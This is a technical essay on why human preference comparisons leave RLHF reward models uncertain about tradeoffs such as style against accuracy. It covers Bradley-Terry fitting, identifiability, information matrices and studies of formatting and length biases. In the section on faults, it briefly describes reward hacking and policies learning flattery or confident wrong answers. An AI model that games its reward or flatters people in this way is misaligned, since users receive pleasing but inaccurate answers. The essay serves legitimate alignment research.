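# Why preference data leave reward models uncertain about safety tradeoffs

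## How comparisons become a reward and then a trained model

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a language model's response. Developers train it on records of people choosing between two responses to the same prompt, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It spares developers from having to define a good response, which nobody knows how to do for most requests. But people record only which response they chose, so developers don't learn their reasons.

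Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult can safely take in a day. One response has a heading, bullet points and a confident tone, but it puts the limit at 8 grams, which is dangerously wrong. The other gives the usual limit of 4 grams in one plain sentence. A rater picks the first. The prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice make up one *preference pair*.

The rater may have chosen this answer because she didn't know the limit and had only the presentation to go on. She may have assumed the confident answer was better informed, and so rewarded an error while trying to reward accuracy. It is also possible, but less likely, that she spotted the error and thought the layout made up for it, or that she was tired and clicked the wrong button. The dataset records the same label in every case. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the label as a rich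 judgement compressed into a single comparison, from which a model can hardly learn which quality decided the choice. The chosen answer doesn't have to be correct either, since it is often just the better of the ones on the screen, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF.

Asking raters about their priorities doesn't obviously help. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people reported how much seven attributes of a response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. The stated priorities tracked how people perceived the responses, but predicted little about which concrete features their ratings rewarded. Free-text comments were more predictive, as people who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight. That may not extend to errors such as a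 wrong dose, which are harder for raters to see than length.

### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, and later work used its version of the method as a template. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The researchers then sampled four to nine responses, mostly from models fine-tuned this way, to each of 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so any single label is a noisy measure even of the group's preferences.

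According to Lambert, teams still try to draw their response pairs from the model in training or a closely related one, because models have different writing patterns. Many interfaces also let raters mark how strongly they prefer one response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but training commonly uses only which response they preferred.

To get from wins and losses to scores, developers assume the *Bradley-Terry model*. It makes the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depend only on the difference in their rewards:

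$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give even odds. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model $r_\theta$ is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number where it used to output a next word. Writing $y_w$ for the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ for the other, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise

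$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

A pair adds 0.69 to this loss when the two responses score the same, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. If 73 of 100 raters favour the same response, the loss is lowest when that response scores about 1 higher than the other. The fitted reward therefore reproduces how often raters chose one response over another, whatever their reasons.

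The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability. The comparisons therefore don't determine the absolute level of the scores. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting their scores until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. This particular gap in the data does no harm, because a language model answering a prompt only has to choose among responses to that prompt.

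The language model in training is the *policy*, written $\pi$: for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. Ouyang and colleagues used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to push up the following quantity (their final models had an extra term to preserve performance on ordinary text):

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

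The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the fine-tuned model that training started from, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the policy that solves this problem exactly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

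In one of his worked examples, the reference policy picks the first of two options 60% of the time. The first option's reward is higher by 1.5 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so the optimal policy picks it 96.8% of the time. Because the reward is inside an exponential, a moderate gap in reward produces near certainty, and a moderate error in that gap is amplified in the same way.

In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy generates $n$ responses and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest, without changing any parameters. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparison pairs without fitting a separate reward model, by substituting $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss. Both methods are still subject to the limits of the comparisons. Rawat points out that DPO, like Bradley-Terry fitting, determines reward differences only across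 the range of responses that people compared.

### Where such rewards stand in 2026

Preference rewards are now used alongside two other kinds. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes verifiable rewards, where a program checks a maths answer or a piece of code, and rubric rewards, where a language model grades the response against written criteria. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check, while preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque.

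NVIDIA's open models are a reasonable example of how developers divide training between RLHF and other methods. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage of reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, a second stage trains on software engineering, and RLHF comes last, to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an RLHF stage that uses a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. The prompts come partly from human preference datasets. The developers then correct the scores for length and add a bonus for conciseness, presumably because they did not want the comparisons alone to determine how length affects the reward.

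Other kinds of reward also require someone to decide how much each quality counts. A check on the final answer establishes whether it is correct, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* observes that the check does not determine what else to reward or by how much. Someone writing a rubric at least has to choose criteria that others can read, whereas the weights in a preference reward come from fitting it to the comparisons.

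### Features, weights and what the data can settle

Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, lists some of what goes into the single number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the rater's culture and the interface she used. Call any describable property of a response a *feature*. Real reward models don't contain a tidy list of features with a weight beside each, but a toy reward that does makes the difficulty easy to see. Let $s$ measure how polished a response is and $a$ how accurate:

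$$r(x,y) = w_s\, s(x,y) + w_a\, a(x,y)$$

The *tradeoff* between the two is the ratio $w_s/w_a$, the amount of accuracy that one unit of style can offset.

If the wrong answer in the paracetamol pair leads by 2 units of style and trails by 1 unit of accuracy, and 73% of raters choose it, the Bradley-Terry model requires $2w_s - w_a = 1$. Style and accuracy weights $(w_s, w_a)$ of (0.5, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 5) all satisfy this. But for two equally polished responses that differ by one unit of accuracy, these weights predict that raters will choose the more accurate one 50%, 73% and 99% of the time, respectively. Ratings of the original pair therefore can't determine which of these rewards is right.

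If every pair in the dataset sets style against accuracy in that same proportion, a million labels only show more precisely that $2w_s - w_a$ equals 1. The tradeoff is *not identified*, meaning that no number of labels of the same kind can determine it. The term comes from econometrics. Rawat defines identification as whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would produce the same observations.

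Suppose the developers add twenty pairs in which the style is equal and only accuracy differs, and raters pick the accurate response in twelve of them. Now the data do bear on the accuracy weight. The best estimate from those pairs is about 0.4, but the usual 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 1.3, so that a mild dislike of accuracy fits the twenty labels about as well as a fairly strong liking for it. The weight is *weakly identified*, meaning that the data determine it in principle but so loosely that very different values remain in play. With two thousand such pairs and the same split, the interval would shrink to about 0.3 to 0.5. More data works in this case, provided it is the right data. (Statisticians read this kind of precision off a dataset's information matrix.)

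*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between a likelihood that is flat and one that just takes a lot of data to learn from. Its central proposition is that, without further restrictions, comparison probabilities cannot separate what raters value from what they noticed and from their default habits of choice. A Bayesian prior, a bigger reward model or more ordinary labels will not by itself recover what raters would have preferred on reflection. The rater who missed the wrong dose remains indistinguishable from the rater who saw it and didn't mind, and it matters a good deal which rater's preferences the policy learns to satisfy.

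### Three faults with similar symptoms

Imagine a trained model that keeps giving confident, well-formatted, wrong doses. Its developers would want to know why before they tried to repair it.

The preference may be *weakly measured*. Hardly any pairs varied accuracy on its own, so the fitted weight is mostly due to sampling chance, and another batch of labels from the same people might have produced a different model. The developers need pairs in which accuracy varies while style stays the same.

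A preference can also be harmful even when it is measured precisely. If raters reliably favour responses that agree with them, a reward for flattery describes their preferences correctly, and more labels will only make that description more precise. Instructions to raters can cause the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". A reward that fitted the training labels perfectly would still have reflected the priorities that the researchers cared about less. Fixing such a problem takes different instructions, different raters, or a decision to overrule the raters.

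*Over-optimisation* can happen even when the labels contain no mistakes. A learned reward can balance style and accuracy correctly on every response that resembles the ones people compared, but strong enough optimisation will move the policy to responses unlike any of them, where a high score may no longer indicate a good answer. The learned reward then keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, which is one form of *reward hacking*. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, and the natural fixes are raising the penalty, stopping training earlier, or collecting new labels on the policy's new responses.

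Real cases will mix these faults, since an optimiser can also easily exploit a badly estimated weight. The distinction still matters in practice because a higher KL penalty slows the policy's move toward flattery but doesn't correct a reward that favours it.

### The claim to be tested

The thesis is that ordinary preference datasets measure quite precisely what raters will give up for length, formatting and tone, but measure the value of accuracy, honest persuasion and caution only weakly, so policy optimisation settles safety tradeoffs more or less by accident.

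The thesis could be wrong for several reasons. Existing datasets may already contain plenty of pairs that isolate accuracy. A few such pairs may be enough if raters strongly favor accuracy when they can see it. Reward models fitted to the same labels might still give similar safety scores because of what their underlying language models had already learned from text. Or the harmful behavior that researchers have found in trained models may come mostly from preferences that the data measured accurately, in which case better measurement would be the wrong remedy.

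## What a set of comparisons can determine

Some questions about a reward can't be answered no matter how many pairs raters label. Others can be answered only with many labels, and a developer can estimate how many from the features of the pairs before raters see them.

### What more labels never settle

Adding the same amount to the scores of all the responses to one prompt does not change any comparison between them, so a reward's values cannot be compared across prompts. Rawat shows this in a small example where an owner either keeps or replaces an engine. The true reward for keeping it is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage. The reward that DPO implies is 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage, which reverses the order, but the DPO model still predicts every choice between keeping and replacing correctly.

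Comparisons do not determine where zero falls on a reward model's scale. This does no harm in training a policy, but a developer who withheld every response scoring below zero would be relying on an arbitrary cutoff. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

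In a linear reward, the weight on any feature that two responses share cancels when their rewards are subtracted. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), comparisons can determine only the directions in weight space that change reward differences. A weight on "this is a medical question" therefore drops out, because both responses answer the same question. An extra weight on accuracy for medical questions can still affect the difference, but only medical pairs that differ in accuracy provide evidence about it, and a very large dataset may contain few such pairs.

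*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether such a gap matters. The gap is harmless for a given use if all the rewards that would have produced the same data, even with unlimited labels, lead to the same result in that use. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't affect the result of training a policy, but it can change which responses meet a cut-off score.

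Their theorems concern an agent that moves through a sequence of states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats a language model as such an agent, with the prompt as the starting state and each new token as an action that only lengthens the text. Under this description, comparisons of complete responses don't determine how much of the reward each token earned. For example, shifting reward from the heading of the paracetamol answer to the sentence with the dose changes no comparison if the total stays the same. This ambiguity doesn't arise in reward models that score only the finished response, because they don't divide the reward among tokens.

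Skalse and colleagues also found that raters who make mistakes can reveal more about the reward than raters who don't. If everyone always picked the response with the higher reward, unlimited comparisons would reveal the order of the responses but leave at least the scale of the reward unknown. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters pick the lower-reward response less often as the gap in reward grows, so the rate of disagreement shows the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference relies heavily on the assumed form of the noise and on knowing the exact percentage of raters who prefer each response in a pair.

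Because a single label gives no percentage, ordinary RLHF has to learn the strength of a preference entirely from how the model generalises between comparisons, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank*. They tried response times as an additional clue, since people tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. On synthetic data with simulated times, their method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

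The Bradley-Terry model also assumes a fixed spread in raters' judgements, which gives it a unique answer up to a constant. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that if the spread can differ between responses, comparisons cannot determine both the spread and the average reward. Data on how often a response clears each of two fixed standards would make both recoverable. Extra noise that affects every pair equally barely changes the estimated tradeoff, because it shrinks both weights by about the same factor. But when raters don't check facts, their judgements of accuracy become noisier, which shrinks the accuracy weight alone.

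Comparisons also provide no direct evidence about responses that nobody compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training recovers the true choice probabilities on the pairs a dataset covers, provided that some reward can reproduce them. The guarantee does not cover other pairs. In older uses of the model, such as ranking tennis players, each player has a separate score, and a chain of matches must link all the players. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe this connectedness as necessary for a global ranking.

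A reward model's training data has no such chains of comparisons between prompts. The model can still score new responses because it applies one function to all of them, so its predictions are only as good as the way that function extrapolates. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if developers learn a reward in one setting and use it in another where the reachable states are very different, the result depends mostly on *inductive bias*, the learning algorithm's built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others. They also prove that quite small differences between training and deployment can leave the reward unconstrained if actions have different effects in the two settings. That theorem doesn't apply to text generation, because appending a token to a text has the same effect in both.

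Pukdee and colleagues show that when no reward can reproduce the raters' choices, training finds the reward whose predicted probabilities are closest on average, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. So if raters care more about accuracy on medical questions than on others, and the reward has a single weight for accuracy, training will favour the weight that suits the most common questions. In the study's simulations, the average error in predicted choice probabilities after 131,072 comparisons was 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry assumption held and 6.6 points when it did not.

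### How precisely labels measure each weight

Suppose that the reward really is linear and that the pairs do vary in the features that matter. Write $\phi(x,y)$ for the list of a response's features and $w$ for their weights, so that $r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$. For pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second. The probability that a rater picks the first is then

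$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top d_i)$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, a connection that Fang and colleagues also draw, so the standard theory of estimation errors applies. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the rater picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The pair contributes $z_i \log p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)$ to the log-likelihood. Differentiating once with respect to the weights gives $(z_i - p_i)\,d_i$, and differentiating again gives $-p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top$. The label has dropped out. Adding up the pairs and reversing the sign gives the *information matrix*:

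$$I(w) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. With a large dataset, its inverse approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, so the square roots of the inverse's diagonal entries are the standard errors.

The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 when raters split evenly, 0.20 when the reward gap is 1 and only 0.045 when the gap is 3. If almost all raters reject an answer because it is plainly dangerous, the pair shows which answer they prefer but gives little information about how strongly they prefer it. Pukdee and colleagues find that large gaps make it easier to learn the correct order of responses. A dataset of easy pairs can therefore produce a reward model that ranks well but poorly estimates how much raters value accuracy.

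The other factor, $d_i d_i^\top$, contains the squares and products of the feature differences. If two responses are equally accurate, comparing them provides no information about the weight on accuracy, however carefully the rater reads them.

The eigenvectors of the matrix are perpendicular directions in the space of weights. Each is a fixed mixture of features, and errors along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated. An eigenvector's eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the amount of information about that mixture, and the standard error along the eigenvector is $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so directions with small eigenvalues are poorly measured.

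If one response in every pair is 2 units better on style and 1 unit worse on accuracy than the other, as in the paracetamol pair, the matrix has a positive eigenvalue along $(2,-1)$ and a zero eigenvalue along $(1,2)$. Moving the weights along $(1,2)$ does not change any predicted choice. This is why the style and accuracy weights (0.5, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 5), which all lie on one line in this direction, fitted that example equally well. The data do not identify the weights at all along a direction with a zero eigenvalue, and identify them only weakly if the eigenvalue is small but positive.

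### Style and accuracy in 10,000 pairs

Take 10,000 labelled pairs. Style differs in all of them, with a standard deviation of 1, while accuracy differs in only 2%, or 200 pairs, by plus or minus 1. The two differences are uncorrelated. The true weights are 0.5 for style and 1 for accuracy, and to keep the arithmetic simple let $p_i(1-p_i)$ be 1/4 throughout. Then

$$I = \begin{pmatrix} 10{,}000/4 & 0 \\ 0 & 200/4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2500 & 0 \\ 0 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

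The standard error is $1/\sqrt{2500} = 0.02$ for style and $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$ for accuracy. These are slight underestimates, because 1/4 is the largest value the factor can take. With the true probabilities, the standard error for accuracy is about 0.16.

What the policy will act on is the tradeoff. Turned the other way up from before, $w_a/w_s$ is the number of units of style that one unit of accuracy is worth, and its true value here is 2. When the errors in two weights are small and uncorrelated, the squared relative error of their ratio is roughly the sum of their squared relative errors:

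$$\left(\frac{\mathrm{se}(w_a/w_s)}{w_a/w_s}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{0.14}{1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.02}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 0.0200 + 0.0016$$

That gives a relative error of about 15% and a 95% interval for the ratio of 1.4 to 2.6. More than nine tenths of the uncertainty comes from the accuracy weight. Knowing the style weight exactly would barely narrow the interval, because a ratio is never much more precise than the less precise of its two terms. If the interval for the accuracy weight includes zero, as it did in the earlier example with twenty pairs, the data put no upper limit on how much accuracy a unit of style can offset.

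The range of 1.4 to 2.6 is still useful. Two hundred of the 10,000 pairs were enough to establish that raters value accuracy and that they value a unit of it more than a unit of style. This supports the objection that developers may need only a few good pairs. Measuring accuracy as precisely as style would take 500,000 pairs with the same make-up, but few decisions would require that much precision.

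### When accuracy and confidence vary together

The example was generous in letting accuracy vary independently of everything else. Suppose that confidence also differs by plus or minus 1 in the same 200 pairs and in no others, and that the more accurate response is the more confident one in 190 of them. That is a correlation of 0.9. Raters in fact give confidence no weight, but the developers don't know that and have to estimate its weight too. The part of the information matrix for accuracy and confidence is now

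$$50\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The information matrix has an eigenvalue of 95 along the direction in which both weights rise together, and 5 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The labels therefore measure the sum of the weights with a standard error of about 0.15, nearly as well as they measured accuracy alone before, but the standard error on the difference is 0.63. The data show clearly that raters like answers that are accurate and confident, but it remains quite uncertain which of the two qualities they like.

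The error on accuracy by itself rises from 0.14 to 0.32, because a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the variance by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, here about 5.3. The interval for the ratio of accuracy to style widens to between 0.7 and 3.3, so one extra unit of style could be enough for a wrong answer to outscore a correct one, or even three might not be. Of the dataset's 10,000 pairs, only the ten in which accuracy and confidence favor different answers can separate their effects.

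A similar correlation between style and accuracy would barely increase the error on accuracy. Even with a correlation of 0.9 within those 200 pairs, the error would still be about 0.14, because the value of style can be estimated separately from the other 9,800 pairs. Correlation is a problem when the other feature varies only in pairs where accuracy also varies. Such features could plausibly include confidence, the amount of technical detail, and the presence of a citation.

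With ten times as many pairs of the same kind, the interval would shrink to about 1.6 to 2.4, so the weights are weakly identified and more data helps. If the correlation were exactly 1, the smaller eigenvalue would be zero, and no amount of such data would separate the two weights. Collecting pairs in which one response is more accurate and the other more confident would separate them with far fewer pairs than collecting more of every kind.

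### What changes when the features are learned

A neural reward model has no predefined list of features. The results about prompt shifts and uncompared responses still hold, and training still fits common pairs at the expense of rare ones, because none of these results depends on the reward being linear.

The information matrix carries over less completely. If developers freeze the language model and train only a final layer, the network's internal activations play the part of $\phi$ and the formula applies to that layer as it stands. If they train the whole network, they can approximate the reward near the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ by a straight line:

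$$r_\theta(x,y) \approx r_{\hat\theta}(x,y) + \nabla_\theta r_{\hat\theta}(x,y)^\top(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

The difference between the two responses' gradients then replaces $d_i$. This describes only small changes around one trained model. Standard errors computed this way can be too small because they do not account for the possibility that quite different parameters fit the labels equally well.

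The matrix also has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are pairs, so a model with billions of parameters trained on 10,000 comparisons has billions of unmeasured directions. Many of them may not change any score that matters. Problems arise from directions that hardly affect scores on the training pairs but do affect scores on the responses a policy later produces.

Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call *connectivity*. For any two candidate rewards, take the ratio of how much they disagree on the training pairs to how much they disagree on the pairs of interest, where the reward will be used. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all candidates, and their upper bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to it. For a linear reward, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of the training pairs' feature-difference matrix, rescaled by the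 matrix for the pairs of interest. If every feature differs independently by plus or minus 1 in the pairs of interest, the example with style and accuracy has a connectivity of 0.02. Adding confidence as a feature lowers it to 0.002. Allowing more flexible reward functions can lower it further but cannot raise it, because the minimum is then taken over more candidates.

They also computed connectivity on real data. They trained a separate linear layer for each of four public datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each and frozen activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then tested each layer on general instruction-following pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets. The two datasets centred on safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had the lowest connectivity to the test pairs (0.00033 and 0.00009), and the layers trained on them had the lowest accuracy (74.0% and 74.8%).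 The layer trained on UltraFeedback's own training pairs reached 82.2%.

This is reasonable evidence that coverage matters in practice, but the absolute values deserve little weight. On a scale where identical distributions score 1, UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test pairs was only 0.0009, and SHP, a dataset of Reddit preferences, scored higher. The test labels came from another reward model rather than from people. The experiment also showed that safety comparisons cover general requests poorly, but it did not test how well general comparisons cover safety, which the thesis about safety tradeoffs depends on.

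A network with learned features can also vary the tradeoff by context. It can give accuracy more weight in a medical answer than in a film recommendation, as it should. But this flexibility makes the style weight harder to determine. The 9,800 pairs with no difference in accuracy determined that weight only because it was the same everywhere. If a network can give style a different weight on questions of fact, then only pairs on questions of fact provide direct evidence about it.

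Prior training determines what the comparisons leave open. It largely decides which features the reward model can use. Suppose the underlying language model has learned to recognise a confident tone but not that 8 grams of paracetamol is too much. The reward model then has no feature for accuracy, and it attributes accuracy's effect on the raters' choices to confidence. In the example with 190 matching pairs out of 200, confidence would receive a weight of about 0.9, although the raters gave it no weight. More labels would only make that estimate more precise, unless training on them also taught the model to recognise the dosing error.

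Prior training also sets the starting point, and the parameters may not move far from it in poorly measured directions. Plain gradient descent moves them along each eigenvector at a speed proportional to the eigenvalue, so they don't move at all along a direction with an eigenvalue of zero. In the three-feature example, the relevant eigenvalues are 2500, 95 and 5. If all the weights start at zero and training stops when the style weight has moved 99% of the way to its best value, the sum of the accuracy and confidence weights will have moved about 16% of the way to its best value, and the difference between them about 1%. Both weights will be roughly 0.08, although the raters' true weights were 1 and 0. Longer training would eventually separate them, and the adaptive optimisers that developers normally use can speed this up.

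A reward model built on a language model starts with representations learned in pretraining, which are more useful than weights of zero. If the network already represents true and false medical claims differently, even a handful of labels may be enough to teach the model to reward that difference. If the network represents an expert's tone most strongly, the same labels will mostly teach the model to reward the tone. In both cases, only ten pairs in the example could correct the result.

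## What existing preference datasets measure

The style and accuracy examples assumed that some pairs differ in accuracy. Whether a real dataset contains such pairs depends largely on how its makers generated the responses.

### How sampling decides what can differ

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write the probability of a labelled pair as a product of three terms, for the prompt $x$, the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the label $z$:

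$$\Pr(x, y_1, y_2, z) = \Pr(x)\;\Pr(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\;\Pr(z \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

The middle term depends on how developers sample responses. It determines the *measurable preferences*, the features that differ between the two responses often enough for labels to show a preference for or against them. The *expressed preferences* are the features that predict which response raters choose.

The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets both instructed raters to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM sampled responses independently from different models at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random. On abortion or religion, one response might give substantive information while another declined to answer, so PRISM mostly measures preferences about style, tone and refusal. Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses with "diverse values". Those responses have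 a fairly uniform style, but one may recommend luxury options and another budget ones, so the labels show more about which content people prefer.

Neither method selects for pairs that differ in accuracy. Two samples from one model will tend to repeat the paracetamol limit it has learned, so both answers will usually be right or both wrong. A strong model and a weak one will disagree about the limit more often, but the strong model probably also writes the more polished and confident answer. The pairs would resemble the earlier example in which accuracy and confidence matched in 190 of 200 cases, and the labels would barely distinguish accuracy from confidence.

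*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the prompts in several open datasets used for DPO. Requests for information made up 37% to 51% of the prompts in the four general datasets, more than any other category. A shortage of factual questions is therefore probably not the problem, though the figures don't show how often the two responses in a pair disagreed about facts.

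### Finding preferences without guessing them first

Earlier studies usually picked features such as politeness or humour in advance and tested whether raters liked them. Movva and colleagues wanted a method that could find features nobody had thought to test. They converted each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. Then they trained a *sparse autoencoder* on these differences. This is a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from 32 learned features, using only about four at a time, so each feature tends to capture one recognisable kind of contrast.

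A language model named each feature by reading five response pairs in which the feature was strong and describing how the responses differed, for example "uses emojis". A second model applied the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers kept a feature only if those judgements correlated significantly with its numerical values, and on average about 20 of the 32 features passed.

The last step connects features to choices by logistic regression:

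$$P(z = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j u_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $u_j$ is how much more strongly the first response shows feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta_j$ is the feature's effect on the choice. Including $\ell$ separates the effect of length from the effect of a feature such as "gives detailed explanations". The researchers convert $\beta_j$ into a change in predicted win rate at equal length, reported below in percentage points. Each feature has its own regression, so the effects of overlapping features, such as refusing and sounding cautious, can't be added together.

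The paper applied the method to seven datasets. One was from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public site where users enter prompts and vote between two models' answers. The others were Community Alignment, PRISM, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, and the mixture used to train the open model Tulu 3.

The named features predict choices fairly well. The researchers measured this with AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first response won than to a random pair in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.766. The gap between them varied widely across datasets. On Arena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features account for nearly everything the reward model learned. The features don't describe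 most of what it learned on HH-RLHF, where they scored 0.587 and the reward model scored 0.789.

Some raters in Community Alignment also explained their choices in writing. In 5,000 such pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The high rate for random features suggests that the model's standard was loose, but the gap is large enough to show that the active features often reflect reasons people give.

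The effects are correlations, though, and can be misleading. In Community Alignment, responses that mentioned sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, even though about three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one example, a user who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event was advised to rent or buy second-hand clothes for the sake of the environment. Raters probably disliked the advice because it was irrelevant, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when the user asks about it.

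A more important limit for the thesis about accuracy is that Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. They reasoned that correctness might dominate raters' choices on these questions and that text embeddings are unlikely to represent it. Their filter would probably have removed the paracetamol question too, so the absence of accuracy from their lists is not evidence that raters ignore it. If correctness does dominate on factual questions, the thesis is wrong about those questions. Movva and colleagues also suggest that correctness may explain part of the gap between their features and the full reward model, a gap that is widest on HH-RLHF.

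### Length, formatting and tone

Researchers noticed the preference for length first. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2024) showed that much of the measured gain from preference optimisation came from longer responses, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026). *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2024) found the preference directly in human labels. Across 49,865 Arena pairs, the preferred response averaged 192 words and the other 160. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. People and GPT-4 also both favoured bold text, lists and exclamation marks, but only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

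Formatting strongly affects preferences even when length is held equal. On Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 points, and the two responses differed in this formatting in 45% of pairs. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs when the other response used a list lowered a response's win rate by 48 points.

Because formatting is easy to remove, Zhang and colleagues could also test it in isolation. They deleted a pattern from responses that contained it and had various preference models choose between the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of 200 pairs (standard error about 2 points). Five of six open models also favoured bold text, choosing it in 77.5% to 99% of pairs. Results varied much more for emojis, which one model favoured in 15% of pairs and another in 97%. So one reward model can have a strong style preference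 that others don't share.

FsfairX favoured emojis in only 15% of pairs but bold text in 95.5%. Djuhera and colleagues used the same model to check the labels in their open datasets, and its choice matched the recorded one in only 70% to 80% of pairs in the general datasets. The mismatches could be near-ties, labelling mistakes or errors by FsfairX. According to Zhang and colleagues, FsfairX's training data included UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, two of the datasets it checked, so the matches may partly reflect shared formatting preferences.

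Zhang and colleagues also showed that a small amount of data can teach a reward model a format preference. They deleted every pair containing bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose bold text in 57.5% of test pairs and lists in 51%. When they added pairs favouring bold text, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the model chose bold text in 88% of test pairs. Adding the same proportion of pairs favouring lists raised the figure for lists to 77.5%. The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

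This result supports the objection that a few good pairs might be enough for accuracy too. But bold text is an easy case because the added labels were all consistent and a language model can recognise bold markup in any context, whereas recognising a wrong dose requires knowledge of that particular drug.

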